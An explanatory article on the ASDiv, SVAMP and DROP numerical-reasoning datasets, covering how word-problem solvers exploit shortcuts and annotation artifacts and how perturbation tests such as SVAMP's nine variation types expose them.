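# ASDiv, SVAMP and DROP: tests of numerical reasoning and their perturbed versions

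## Word problems, shortcuts and perturbation tests

ASDiv, SVAMP and DROP are English-language datasets that test whether a computer system can work with numbers in ordinary prose. ASDiv and SVAMP contain primary-school arithmetic word problems. DROP contains questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic with information from a paragraph. Researchers have also altered the items in controlled ways, by rewording a sentence, replacing a number or changing the question, to test whether a system with a high score understands the problems or relies on surface cues. SVAMP itself consists of altered ASDiv problems.

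A word problem is a short story containing numbers, followed by a question that can be answered with arithmetic. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) give an example in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, the paper that introduced SVAMP. Jack has 8 pens and Mary has 5. Jack gives Mary 3 pens, and the reader must work out how many Jack has now. They call the story the "body" and the part that states what to find the "question". The solution is 8 − 3 = 5. Mary's original 5 pens aren't needed to solve the problem, but their number happens to equal the answer, so a system that merely copied it would also be marked correct.

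### Solvers that write equations

A solver is any system that answers word problems. *Why are NLP Models Fumbling at Elementary Math?* (Sundaram, Gurajada and colleagues, 2022) traces solvers back to Daniel Bobrow's 1964 program STUDENT, which matched sentences against hand-written patterns. Solvers of that type handled irrelevant details in a story well but handled unforeseen phrasing badly. Statistical methods took over from about 2014, and neural networks followed a few years later.

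Wang, Liu and Shi (2017), in *Deep Neural Solver for Math Word Problems*, set a pattern that many later solvers kept. Suppose Dan has 5 pens and 3 pencils, and Jessica has 4 more pens and 2 fewer pencils than Dan. How many pens and pencils does Jessica have? A program first replaces the numbers with placeholders in order of appearance, so that 5, 3, 4 and 2 become n1, n2, n3 and n4. A neural network, trained on problems paired with their equations, then turns the text into an equation template, n1 + n3 + n2 − n4. Finally the program puts the numbers back and computes 5 + 4 + 3 − 2 = 10, so the network does no arithmetic. The placeholders also give the network fewer patterns to learn, because equations such as (9 × 3) + 7 and (4 × 5) + 2 become the same template.

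Some stories contain numbers that the solution does not need, so Wang and colleagues added a second, smaller network to filter these out. It reached 99.1% accuracy using only the few words around each number. This is suspiciously high, because whether a number such as Mary's 5 pens matters depends on the question, which may be two sentences away and outside the words the network uses. If the nearby words are nearly always enough, the problems must be rather uniform.

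One problem can have several correct equations, which makes training harder. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Translating a Math Word Problem to an Expression Tree*, rewrote equivalent equations into one standard form before training, and the accuracy of one of their networks rose from 59.6% to 66.7%.

Patel and colleagues ran their main experiments on three designs, which also appear in much of the later work:

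- Seq2Seq writes the equation from left to right, one symbol at a time, much as a translation program writes a sentence.
- GTS, which Xie and Sun introduced in *A Goal-Driven Tree-Structured Neural Model for Math Word Problems* (2019), starts from the quantity to find and splits it into smaller goals joined by an operator, until each goal is a known number. For Jack, "pens now" splits into "pens before" minus "pens given away".
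- Graph2Tree, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Graph-to-Tree Learning for Solving Math Word Problems* (2020), builds its equation in a similar way, but first links each number to the nouns, verbs and units that describe it and records which numbers are larger than which.

Zhang and colleagues added the record of larger and smaller numbers because placeholders erase size, and without that record a solver may well subtract the wrong way round. A strict placeholder network also receives the same input whether Jack starts with 8 pens or 80. It therefore cannot fail a test that changes only the numbers, and passing one is not evidence of ability.

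Large language models usually write the answer directly, often after working through some steps in words. The digits are part of their input, so changing the numbers can cause errors. These errors are also harder to interpret, because a language model can choose the right operation and then miscalculate, whereas a wrong answer from Graph2Tree means a wrong equation.

Before ASDiv, MAWPS was the usual English benchmark for solvers that write equations. Koncel-Kedziorski, Roy and colleagues compiled it from earlier datasets and websites and described it in *MAWPS: A Math Word Problem Repository* (2016). They warned that a system can form spurious associations between words and solutions when the problems in a dataset share much of their wording. Patel and colleagues used a version of MAWPS with 2,373 problems.

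### Shortcuts and artifacts

Patel and colleagues found that Graph2Tree solved 88.7% of MAWPS problems when they supplied it with word representations from RoBERTa, a language model trained on a large body of text. The network may have learned to pick out the quantities, work out how they relate and choose the operation accordingly. Or it may have relied on a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on a test set without using the ability the test is meant to measure.

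*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the experimenters moved the shapes to other corners, it fell to random guessing, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. Testing it on more pictures with the old arrangement would not have exposed this, since judging by position and judging by shape give the same answers on those pictures. The usual way of testing a solver has the same weakness, because researchers split a single collection of problems at random into training and test sets.

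For word problems, a shortcut can be as simple as reacting to one word. Patel and colleagues built a solver that had no information about word order, trained it on ASDiv problems, and examined which words carried weight in its predictions. Given a story in which John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses, it put all its weight on "every" and correctly multiplied 3 by 8. They then changed the story so that John delivers 24 letters in all and the unknown is the number of houses. The solver again relied on "every" and multiplied, giving 72 instead of 8. Patel and colleagues criticize the test because a solver this brittle can still score well on it, but they do not claim that full solvers work this way.

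Earlier experiments also suggest that a program can solve many word problems without understanding algebra. In 2017, Wang and colleagues compared their network with a program that looked up the training problem sharing the most words with the new one and reused its equation template. On Math23K, a collection of about 23,000 Chinese school problems, the lookup program solved 47.2% and the network 58.1%. On a collection of 514 algebra problems, the lookup program solved 70.1% and the network less than 18%.

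Shortcuts rely on artifacts, which are regularities that come from how a dataset was made. The best-known case is in natural language inference, where a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or leaves the matter open. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, paid workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each type. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The right label depends on the premise, yet the classifier chose it for 67.0% of SNLI, where always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied text, it reached about 53%, compared with a baseline of about 35%.

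The workers' habits were the cause. To write a false hypothesis quickly, they often negated something, so words like "nobody" and "never" became signs of contradiction. To write an undecided one, they added a purpose or a cause, as in a dog running "to catch a stick". Some of these habits seem to come from the example in the workers' instructions, which used that phrase. The habits skewed the distribution of words across labels without making any individual item wrong. This was hard to repair afterwards because removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes the word a sign of the other two labels.

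Gururangan and colleagues then scored three strong systems that had been given both sentences, separating the items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right from those it got wrong. The best of the three scored 93.4% on the first group of SNLI items and 72.7% on the second. Other datasets had the same problem. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) reports that Poliak and colleagues found in 2018 that hypothesis-only systems beat the baseline of always choosing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also found artifacts in datasets written by language models instead of human workers.

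When a classifier that sees only hypotheses succeeds, this proves that they contain a cue to the label, but not that a system with both sentences uses it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) restates this distinction in reviewing this work. A dataset can also contain a shortcut that such a classifier fails to find. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a dataset with one code word planted in each premise and one in each hypothesis. Neither word reveals the label alone, but the two together do, so a system that sees both sentences can score 100% without any inference.

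Patel and colleagues adapted the method to word problems, but they trained their solvers on complete problems and removed the question only at test time, so nothing in the training forced the solvers to rely on the body alone. Graph2Tree still produced the expected answer for 77.7% of MAWPS. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that the solvers exploit artifacts in the bodies, and it is better evidence for that than a classifier trained on half the input would be. But it doesn't show that a solver ignores the question when there is one. A person who heard only that Jack had 8 pens and gave 3 away, and who had to give an answer, would probably say 5, because stories about giving things away tend to end with a question about what is left. The 77.7% shows how predictable the questions in MAWPS are. To find out whether a solver uses the question, an experimenter has to change the question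 and see whether the answer changes.

### Perturbation tests

A perturbation is a controlled change to a test item, made to see whether the solver responds correctly. The table lists the main kinds, with the problem about Jack's pens as the original item.

| Perturbation | Example | Correct response | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-preserving change | Tell of the gift first, and only then how many pens each child had | The answer stays at 5 | The solver depends on wording, order or added detail that has no bearing on the answer |
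| Answer-changing edit | Put the question about Mary instead of Jack | The answer moves from 5 to 8 | The solver misses or misuses a detail that decides the answer |
| Deletion of needed text | Remove the question | No answer follows from the rest, so accuracy should drop to what guessing would give | The remaining text contains a cue to the expected answer |

Checking how outputs relate to one another is an idea from software engineering. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced the CheckList method for testing language systems, distinguishes invariance tests, where the output should stay the same, from directional tests, where it should change in a specified way. These tests don't need items with known answers, because they compare the system's outputs before and after the input is changed. Arithmetic allows a stricter test. If the question asks about Mary instead of Jack, the solver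 must answer 8, not just something other than 5.

A perturbation test needs both answer-preserving and answer-changing edits. A program that replied "5" to every version of Jack's problem would pass all the answer-preserving ones. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) calls a system oversensitive if it reacts to changes that leave the meaning alone, and overstable if it fails to react to changes that alter the meaning. Reducing one weakness can worsen the other. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that a classifier can become so resistant to small changes that it ignores some that should change its output.

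Irrelevant information, an added sentence that the solution does not need, is hard to classify under these names. The correct answer stays the same, so by the table it is an answer-preserving change. But it also adds to the story's meaning, and a solver that uses the new number in its equation has wrongly treated the sentence as relevant. The 2017 paper on reading comprehension classifies that failure as overstability. For word problems, it is simplest to classify a change by its effect on the answer and diagnose the failure case by case.

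Accuracy can also drop for reasons other than reliance on shortcuts. Paraphrases often shift the meaning slightly, so a solver may be marked wrong for a correct answer because the answer key no longer fits the problem. An edited problem may also need an extra step or use clumsier English, which makes it harder for children as well as for solvers. The most informative experiments therefore change one thing at a time and keep the altered problem about as difficult as the original.

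In all of this work, "understanding" means that the solver's answer changes correctly when it should change and otherwise stays the same. The tests compare outputs and do not examine how the solver arrived at them. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by seeing fine differences of colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the skill once the researchers controlled for odour. Similarly, a perturbation test can expose a shortcut that its changes would break, but a solver that passes may still rely on some other cue that the experimenters left in place.

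## ASDiv: a varied collection of school word problems

Perturbation tests can expose shortcuts in an existing dataset, but compilers can also try to leave fewer shortcuts when they build one, by collecting problems that differ from one another as much as possible. Miao, Liang and Su (2020) took this approach in *A Diverse Corpus for Evaluating and Developing English Math Word Problem Solvers*. Their dataset, ASDiv, contains 2,305 English word problems covering most of the problem types taught in primary school. "AS" stands for Academia Sinica, the research academy in Taiwan where they worked, and "Div" stands for "diverse".

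### Copied equations and faulty annotations

Miao and colleagues thought that many existing collections were too repetitive and that the large ones contained too many errors. Repetition matters because a solver can reuse the equation of a similar training problem, as Wang and colleagues' lookup program did. Huang, Shi and colleagues had already described a program of this kind, SIM, in *How Well Do Computers Solve Math Word Problems?* (2016). Once it has an equation template, SIM also finds the training problem with that template whose wording is closest to the new problem, and uses it as a guide to where each new number goes.

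On the collection of 514 algebra problems that Wang and colleagues also used, SIM solved 71.2%, while two much more elaborate solvers solved 68.7% and 79.7%. On Dolphin18K, a new collection of 18,460 problems from the Yahoo! Answers website, SIM solved only 16.7%. Dolphin18K has 5,871 equation templates, while the smaller collection has just 28, each with at least six problems, so SIM nearly always had a suitable equation to copy there.

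Miao and colleagues examined MathQA most closely of the large collections. Amini, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) took its 37,000 multiple-choice problems from an older collection, AQuA. Crowd workers had built much of AQuA by slightly changing the stories or numbers in about 30,000 seed problems. As a result, 85% of the problems in MathQA are identical to at least one other problem except for names and numbers. In one group of 105 problems, a train passes a pole, and only its speed and the time it takes vary.

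Every MathQA problem comes with a formula and a labelled answer. Miao and colleagues calculated the result of each formula for the problems that need only arithmetic, and 27% of the results did not match the labelled answer. They inspected 30 of the mismatches and attributed about 20 to a wrong formula, 7 to a faulty problem text and 3 to an unusable answer. In one faulty text, two numbers have a least common multiple of 495, a highest common factor of 5 and a sum of 10, but the sum should be 100. One of the unusable answers is "none of these", for the problem 9886 + x = 13200. Miao and colleagues give the correct answer as 3414, but it is 3314.

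Amini and colleagues had reported much better figures, with experts judging 92% of a sample of 500 annotations valid. The annotation software also accepted a formula only if its result was very close to the right answer. The errors may have come from another step, in which Amini and colleagues covered more problems by copying formulas between those whose texts differed by only a few words. Such small differences can change the calculation.

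### Building ASDiv

Miao and colleagues gathered problems from 28 websites. They dropped or rewrote any problem that closely resembled one they already had. A research assistant who knew the field then labelled each problem with its type, equation, answer and school grade, from 1 to 6. The assistant kept any labels that the websites supplied, but only 22.6% of the source problems came with an equation. Academia Sinica published the data file online. The file stores each problem's body and question separately, so an experimenter can easily delete or replace the question.

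ASDiv relied on one annotator. This would be a weakness in many language datasets, where people's judgments differ, but Miao and colleagues argue that a word problem has a definite answer, so care matters more than agreement between annotators. They used a program to check every equation against its answer and relabelled the problems that failed. They then checked 480 problems by hand, 20 of each type, and found no mistakes.

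A clean sample of that size suggests an error rate below 1%. However, the program cannot detect a misreading that affects both the equation and the answer, and some problems have more than one reasonable reading. In an example on the dataset's web page, Sam invites 9 friends to a birthday party, 6 can't come, and Sam wants enough cupcakes for each person to have exactly 2. The labelled answer is (9 − 6) × 2 = 6, which counts the three guests but not Sam.

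### Problem types and grades

The 24 problem types describe the kind of calculation a problem calls for. They fall into three groups.

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic arithmetic (14 types) | Addition, subtraction, difference, multiplication, three kinds of division, sum, surplus, number operations, three kinds of changing quantity, multi-step problems | Tim gives away 3 kittens and then 6 more, and has 9 left. How many were there at first? (18) |
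| Aggregative operations (6 types) | Comparison, operations on sets, ratio, number patterns, algebra with one unknown, algebra with two | A bakery bakes 5, 7, 10, 14 and 19 loaves on successive days. How many will it bake next? (25) |
| Additional knowledge (4 types) | Greatest common divisor, least common multiple, geometry, unit conversion | Mrs. Hilt will buy shoes in 11 days. How many minutes is that? (15,840) |

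Some of these types share an operation and differ in the story. In problems about a changing quantity, for example, the unknown can be the starting value, the change or the final value. In the problem about Jack's pens, the final value is unknown. Division problems can have an exact answer or one that must be rounded up or down to fit the story. Ten children need three cars if each car seats four, but ten dollars buys only two tickets at four dollars each.

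Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues review the field from the viewpoint of mathematics education in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025). They class the problems in ASDiv as standard ones, which a pupil can solve by applying arithmetic directly to the given numbers, and contrast them with problems where the pupil must think about the real situation. One such problem asks how many 1-metre planks Steve can cut from four planks of 2.5 metres. The answer is 8, because Steve can't join the half-metre leftovers into whole planks. ASDiv's division problems with rounding come close to this type, but there are few of them. Patel and colleagues counted fewer than 20 of each kind in ASDiv-A, the arithmetic part of the collection.

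The grades follow the order in which schools teach the material. Most of the basic arithmetic is in grades 1 to 4, with multiplication and division concentrated in grades 3 and 4. Ratios, common divisors and similar topics appear more often in grades 5 and 6.

### Measuring variety

To decide which problems were too similar, Miao and colleagues devised a measure they call lexicon usage diversity. A program first reduces each word to its dictionary form, removes very common words such as "has" and "how", and replaces names and numbers with general symbols. It then gives each problem Pᵢ a score:

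LDᵢ = 1 − max over j ≠ i of ½ [BLEU(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) + BLEU(Pⱼ, Pᵢ)]

Researchers devised BLEU, a score between 0 and 1, to compare machine translations with human ones. It uses the share of single words in one text that also occur in the other, and the same share for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the fourth root of the product of these four shares, reduced if the first text is shorter than the second. Swapping the texts can change the score, so the formula averages both directions. It then takes the highest average, which is the one for the problem's closest neighbour. A problem with an exact double gets a diversity score of 0, however unusual it is otherwise.

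Take two short problems:

- Dan has 5 pens. He buys 3 pens. How many pens does he have now?
- Mary has 9 pens. She buys 4 pens. How many pens does she have now?

After the program removes the common words and masks the names and numbers, both problems become "[name] [number] pen buy [number] pen many pen". Every word and run of words matches, so BLEU is 1 in both directions and the diversity score is 1 − 1 = 0.

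If Mary loses 4 pens instead of buying them, 7 of the 8 single words still match, along with 5 of the 7 pairs, 3 of the 6 runs of three and 1 of the 5 runs of four. The product of 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5 is 0.0625, and its fourth root is 0.5. The diversity score is therefore 0.5.

The problems in ASDiv have an average score of 0.49. So if two very short problems are identical, changing one verb in one of them is enough to make them about as different as a typical ASDiv problem and its closest neighbour. The score also gives no special weight to the word that decides the answer. Replacing "buys" with "finds" would raise it just as much as replacing "buys" with "loses", although only the second change turns an addition into a subtraction.

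MathQA averages 0.05. Part of the difference comes from the way Miao and colleagues made the comparison:

- They had used this same measure to remove similar problems from ASDiv, so a high score was to be expected.
- They compared each ASDiv problem only with others of its type, but compared problems across the whole collection where there were no type labels. With fewer candidates, the closest neighbour tends to be further away.
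- A large collection offers more candidates than a small one, which lowers its average.

None of this explains away the duplicates in MathQA, but it makes smaller differences between collections hard to interpret.

Miao and colleagues also compared the grammar of the problems by replacing each word with its part of speech. In MathQA, 87% of problems have exactly the same sequence of parts of speech as another problem, compared with 4% in ASDiv.

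### The first solver results

Miao and colleagues tested GTS, the neural network that splits a goal into smaller goals, and two older statistical solvers, LCA++ and UnitDep. *Unit Dependency Graph and its Application to Arithmetic Word Problem Solving* (Roy and Roth, 2016) describes both statistical solvers. LCA++ estimates whether each number is irrelevant and which operation connects each pair of numbers, then searches for the equation that best fits these estimates. UnitDep adds information about units. Suppose Isabel picks 66 flowers, 10 of them wilt, and each bouquet takes 8. The 8 is a number of flowers per bouquet and the question asks for bouquets, so the solver should divide by 8.

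All three solvers handle only the four basic operations. Miao and colleagues therefore built a subset, ASDiv-A, from the 1,218 ASDiv problems that need only these operations, use no number twice and require no number from outside the text. They applied the same conditions to MathQA, which left 4,117 problems, and then removed those whose formulas and answers disagreed. They called the remaining 3,000 problems MathQA-C, with "C" for "consistent".

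They tested the solvers by five-fold cross-validation, which means dividing a collection into five parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other four.

| Collection | Problems | Average diversity | LCA++ | UnitDep | GTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA-C | 3,000 | 0.08 | Failed to run | Failed to run | 86% |
| ASDiv-A | 1,218 | 0.50 | 68% | 78% | 68% |
| ASDiv | 2,305 | 0.49 | 36% | 37% | 36% |

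Accuracy on the full ASDiv also fell as the school grade rose. GTS solved 64% of the problems for grade 1, 60% for grade 2, 47% for grade 3 and 34% for grade 4, but only 7% for grade 5 and 1% for grade 6. The two statistical solvers did best in grade 2 and also solved 1% of the problems for grade 6.

The solvers score low on the full collection mostly because they were built for only some of its problem types. ASDiv-A makes up 53% of ASDiv, so a solver that got 68% of ASDiv-A right and everything else wrong would score 36% overall, the same as GTS and LCA++. An equation solver limited to the four operations cannot express a greatest common divisor, and problems that require one are concentrated in the top two grades. The 1% score in grade 6 is therefore a poor measure of the solvers' reading comprehension.

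Miao and colleagues concluded that solvers were still far behind people. They reported no human scores, but sixth-graders surely solve more than 1% of the problems written for their grade.

Better solvers soon raised the scores on ASDiv-A. Patel and colleagues obtained 71.4% with GTS and 81.2% when they gave it word representations from RoBERTa. Graph2Tree with the same representations reached 82.2%.

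### Does variety make problems harder?

Miao and colleagues infer from their results that less diverse collections produce higher scores and so exaggerate what solvers can do. Their table is weak evidence for this. ASDiv and ASDiv-A are almost equally diverse, yet GTS scored 36% on ASDiv and 68% on ASDiv-A. The remaining comparison is between MathQA-C and ASDiv-A, which differ in much besides diversity. MathQA-C has about two and a half times as many problems to learn from, and they come from material for graduate admission tests instead of primary school.

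More controlled experiments do support a weaker version of the claim. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues took a collection of 508 problems and selected the half in which problems shared the fewest words, along with a random half for comparison. A solver scored 72.2% on the full collection, 67.2% on the random half and 63.6% on the half with little shared wording. On a second collection, with a different solver, the figures were 68.7%, 66.8% and 61.1%. Reducing shared wording thus lowered the score by about 4 points in the first collection and 6 in the second. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues concluded that size matters less than overlap, but in the first collection halving the data lowered the score more than reducing overlap did.

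Roy and Roth found a bigger effect in a collection of 831 problems. LCA++ scored 79.4% on all of them, 63.6% on a half chosen for varied wording, and 74.7% on a half chosen for varied equations. Since the halves are the same size, the 11-point gap between them cannot come from the amount of data. UnitDep showed a similar gap, scoring 68.9% and 79.5% on the same halves.

Varied wording also seems to make ASDiv-A useful for training. Patel and colleagues trained Graph2Tree on ASDiv-A and got 82% on MAWPS, which has a diversity of 0.26 and almost twice as many problems. A solver trained on MAWPS got 73% on ASDiv-A. Some of that difference must come from ASDiv-A being the harder test, because Graph2Tree also does better on MAWPS when it is trained and tested on the same collection. Still, training on the smaller, more varied collection prepared the solver reasonably well for the larger one.

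But the measure misses other kinds of repetition. ASDiv-A has only 19 equation templates, compared with 39 in MAWPS, and always choosing the most common one would solve 21.2% of its problems. Varied wording doesn't remove artifacts either, since Graph2Tree still gave the expected answer for 64.4% of ASDiv-A after Patel and colleagues removed the question from each problem. Similarly, *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that standard measures used in research on solutions written by language models, including ones based on word overlap, fail to capture differences in mathematical approach.

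SVAMP has a diversity of only 0.22, yet solvers do much worse on it than on ASDiv-A. Patel and colleagues conclude that diversity of wording is not a reliable sign of a dataset's quality. The point about copied equations still holds, because the diversity formula compares SVAMP problems with one another, while the solvers learned from ASDiv-A and MAWPS. Copying works when a test problem is very close to a training problem that has the same equation, as is usually the case in MathQA. A SVAMP problem is often very close to an ASDiv-A problem the solver has already seen, but is changed so that it needs a different equation, and copying then gives the wrong answer.

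## SVAMP: small changes that alter or preserve the answer

SVAMP (Simple Variations on Arithmetic Math word Problems) contains 1,000 English problems that Patel and colleagues wrote by altering 100 problems from ASDiv-A. They built it because two experiments on MAWPS and ASDiv-A had made them doubt that high scores on those datasets meant much. Every SVAMP problem suits grades 1 to 4 and needs at most two operations, yet the best solver they tested in 2021 answered fewer than half correctly.

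### Deleting the question and ignoring word order

In one experiment, solvers trained on complete problems had to answer test problems with the question removed. In the other, a solver with no information about word order answered complete problems.

| Solver and test | MAWPS | ASDiv-A |
|---|---|---|
| Graph2Tree, complete problems | 88.7% | 82.2% |
| Graph2Tree, question deleted | 77.7% | 64.4% |
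| Solver without word order, complete problems | 77.9% | 51.2% |
| Most common equation template every time | 17.7% | 21.2% |

The other models also lost little accuracy when the question was missing. Across Seq2Seq, GTS and Graph2Tree, accuracy fell by 9 to 12 points on MAWPS and 18 to 21 on ASDiv-A.

The solver without word order is a simplified Seq2Seq network. An ordinary Seq2Seq network processes a text word by word, so its representation of each word also reflects the words around it. Patel and colleagues replaced the part that processes the text with a network that processes each word separately and averages the results. The part that writes the equation can still give some words more weight than others, but it cannot distinguish "Jack gave Mary" from "Mary gave Jack".

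The fairest comparison leaves out RoBERTa, because its usual word representations also depend on neighbouring words. Without it, Seq2Seq scored 79.7% on MAWPS and 55.5% on ASDiv-A, while the order-blind version scored 75.1% and 46.3%. Removing word order therefore lowered this model's accuracy by only about 5 to 9 points, even though word order determines who gives what to whom.

The weights suggest that the order-blind solver usually relied on a single word. In the problem about John's letters, "every" alone made it multiply, and "each" could trigger division. Asked how many apples are green in a box of 10 with 6 red and the rest green, the solver correctly computed 10 − 6. When the text stated that each apple is either red or green, it divided 10 by 6 and answered 1.67. It also seems to have used the order of the numbers, which the placeholders preserve. If Mike had 8 games, gave some away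 and has 5 left, it correctly computed 8 − 5. When the story mentioned the 5 before the 8, it computed 5 − 8 and answered −3.

Newcomb and Kalita (2022), in *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers*, went further and deleted classes of words from the test problems. When they removed all nouns and verbs, the accuracy of the ordinary Seq2Seq solver from the SVAMP paper fell from 85.7% to 55.3% on MAWPS and from 71.6% to 51.9% on ASDiv-A. Because the solver still answered more than half of the problems correctly with so little of the story left, they conclude that it probably does not reason about the events in the story.

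One of Newcomb and Kalita's own examples weakens this conclusion. Virginia starts with some eggs, Amy takes some away, and the question is how many Virginia ends with. After the deletions, the solver still receives both numbers, the word "away" and "How many with?", from which a person would probably guess subtraction too. When they left only the numbers, accuracy fell to 12.2% on MAWPS and 17.1% on ASDiv-A, below the score for always choosing the most common template. So the solver does depend on the words, but often needs only a few of them.

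### Guessable questions

People can often guess a missing question, as with the story about Jack's pens, so a solver that scores well without the question is not necessarily flawed. It may still use the question properly when given one.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this objection in natural language inference. They collected examples that a simpler classifier had labelled correctly from part of the input or from word cues alone. They then edited the rest of each example by hand so that the right label changed, producing 600 edited examples across eight kinds of label change. A system trained on complete inputs scored between 75% and 90% on seven of the eight kinds and 42% on the other. It had evidently learned to use information the simpler classifier didn't use, though not reliably.

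*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) criticizes the kind of test that Patel and colleagues ran, which removes part of the input to a system trained on complete inputs. If the system gives the same answer, it may normally ignore that part. But the system was not trained on incomplete inputs, so its response to them may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. The paper proposes replacing the part with one from another example instead of deleting it.

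In language inference, replacing the premise with one from elsewhere nearly always leaves the hypothesis undecided, so a system that gave any other verdict should change it. Trained systems did so at least 97% of the time on the RTE dataset, but only 47% to 82% of the time on MultiNLI. On the reading comprehension datasets tested, systems that received only the question did very well, yet systems trained on complete inputs still changed their answers more than 95% of the time. A system's answers can therefore depend on the full input even when part of it is enough to guess them.

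Random replacement doesn't work for word problems, because a question about oranges has no answer after a story about pens. Patel and colleagues first tried a different check. For each solver, they called a test problem "easy" if the solver had answered it correctly without the question, and "hard" otherwise. They then gave the solver the complete problems and compared its accuracy on the two sets.

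| Problems | Seq2Seq | GTS | Graph2Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAWPS, easy | 86.8% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| MAWPS, hard | 86.7% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| ASDiv-A, easy | 91.3% | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| ASDiv-A, hard | 56.1% | 65.3% | 63.3% |

Patel and colleagues note that most of the correct answers come from the easy problems, and infer that the solvers rely on simple patterns in the body. But the table also shows that the solvers use the question. Graph2Tree by definition fails on every hard problem when the question is missing, but with the question it solves 63.3% of the hard problems in ASDiv-A, or about 23% of the whole collection.

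Some problems may be hard in both conditions because they are more complicated, which could also explain the gap between easy and hard problems. A story with three numbers allows more questions than a story with two, so the question is harder to guess, and it may also need a longer equation. Graph2Tree solved 93.3% of the ASDiv-A problems with two numbers but only 59.0% of those with three. On MAWPS, Seq2Seq shows no gap between easy and hard problems.

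Keeping the story and changing the question gives better evidence. *Don't be Blind to Questions* (Liang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) gives an example with a solver called MWP-BERT. Mr. Wang cycles from home to school at 16 kilometres per hour, which takes 0.2 hours, and walks at 4 kilometres per hour. When the question was how long the walk to school takes, the solver correctly output (16 × 0.2) ÷ 4. When it was the easier question of how far away the school is, the solver output the same equation, although the answer is just 16 × 0.2.

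This example comes from UnbiasedMWP, a Chinese collection. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2022) built it for this purpose and described it in *Unbiased Math Word Problems Benchmark for Mitigating Solving Bias*. They took 2,907 problems from an educational website and listed other equations that could be formed from the numbers in each story. Annotators then wrote a new question for every equation that made sense, which brought the total to 10,264 problems. A solver called Bert2Tree, trained only on original problems, scored 73.0% on original test problems and 34.9% on the test set that included the new questions.

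The objection therefore explains why a solver might guess well when the question is missing, but a solver that still gives the likely answer after the question has changed is failing. SVAMP tests for this failure and several others.

### Seeds and variations

Patel and colleagues chose ASDiv-A as their source because it seemed harder and of better quality than MAWPS. They kept four groups of problems (addition, subtraction, multiplication and division). They left out ASDiv's rarer types, such as division with rounding, and any problem that was longer than 40 words or needed more than one operation.

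To pick typical problems, they used RoBERTa to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. They then sorted the problems in each group into clusters using k-means, a standard clustering method, and took the problem nearest the centre of each cluster as a seed. This produced 28 seeds for addition, 33 for subtraction, 19 for multiplication and 20 for division.

Patel et al. and some of their co-workers then wrote new versions of each seed by hand, using nine kinds of variation. The table shows the correct answers in brackets.

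| Group | Variation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sensitivity | Same object, different structure | Allan brings 2 balloons and Jake 4. How many are there? (6) | How many more does Jake have than Allan? (2) |
| Question sensitivity | Different object, same structure | A school has 542 girls and 387 boys, and 290 boys join. How many pupils are there? (1,219) | How many boys are there? (677) |
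| Question sensitivity | Different object, different structure | Workers pick 83 sacks of 12 oranges a day. How many sacks do they pick in 6 days? (498) | How many oranges do they pick per day? (996) |
| Reasoning ability | Add relevant information | Ryan studies English for 4 hours a day and Chinese for 3. How many hours is that? (7) | How many hours is that over 3 days? (21) |
| Reasoning ability | Change information | Jack has 142 pencils and gives Dorothy 31. How many does Jack have now? (111) | Dorothy has 142 pencils and Jack gives her 31. How many does Dorothy have now? (173) |
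| Reasoning ability | Invert operation | A glass of juice takes 2 oranges. How many oranges do 6 glasses take? (12) | How many glasses do 12 oranges make? (6) |
| Structural invariance | Change order of objects | John has 8 marbles and 3 stones. How many more marbles than stones? (5) | John has 3 stones and 8 marbles. How many more marbles than stones? (5) |
| Structural invariance | Change order of phrases | Matthew has 27 crackers and shares them equally among 9 friends. How many does each get? (3) | Matthew shares crackers equally among 9 friends. If he had 27, how many does each get? (3) |
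| Structural invariance | Add irrelevant information | Jack has 142 pencils and gives Dorothy 31. How many does Jack have now? (111) | The same, except that Dorothy had 50 pencils before (111) |

Variations that test question sensitivity and reasoning ability change the answer, while those that test structural invariance preserve it. However, for a solver that writes equations over placeholders, changing the order of the quantities can change the required output even though the answer stays the same. The equation is n1 − n2 when the marbles come first and n2 − n1 when the stones come first. In the second case, a solver that always subtracts the later number from the earlier one gets −5.

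The writers followed a fixed sequence. They changed the question, inverted the operation, added relevant information, added irrelevant information, changed the information given, and finally changed the order. At several steps they also altered earlier variants, so one problem can combine several variations. The nine labels occur 1,676 times in the 1,000 problems. In a trial where different writers started from the same five seed problems, they produced mostly the same new problems, with small differences in wording.

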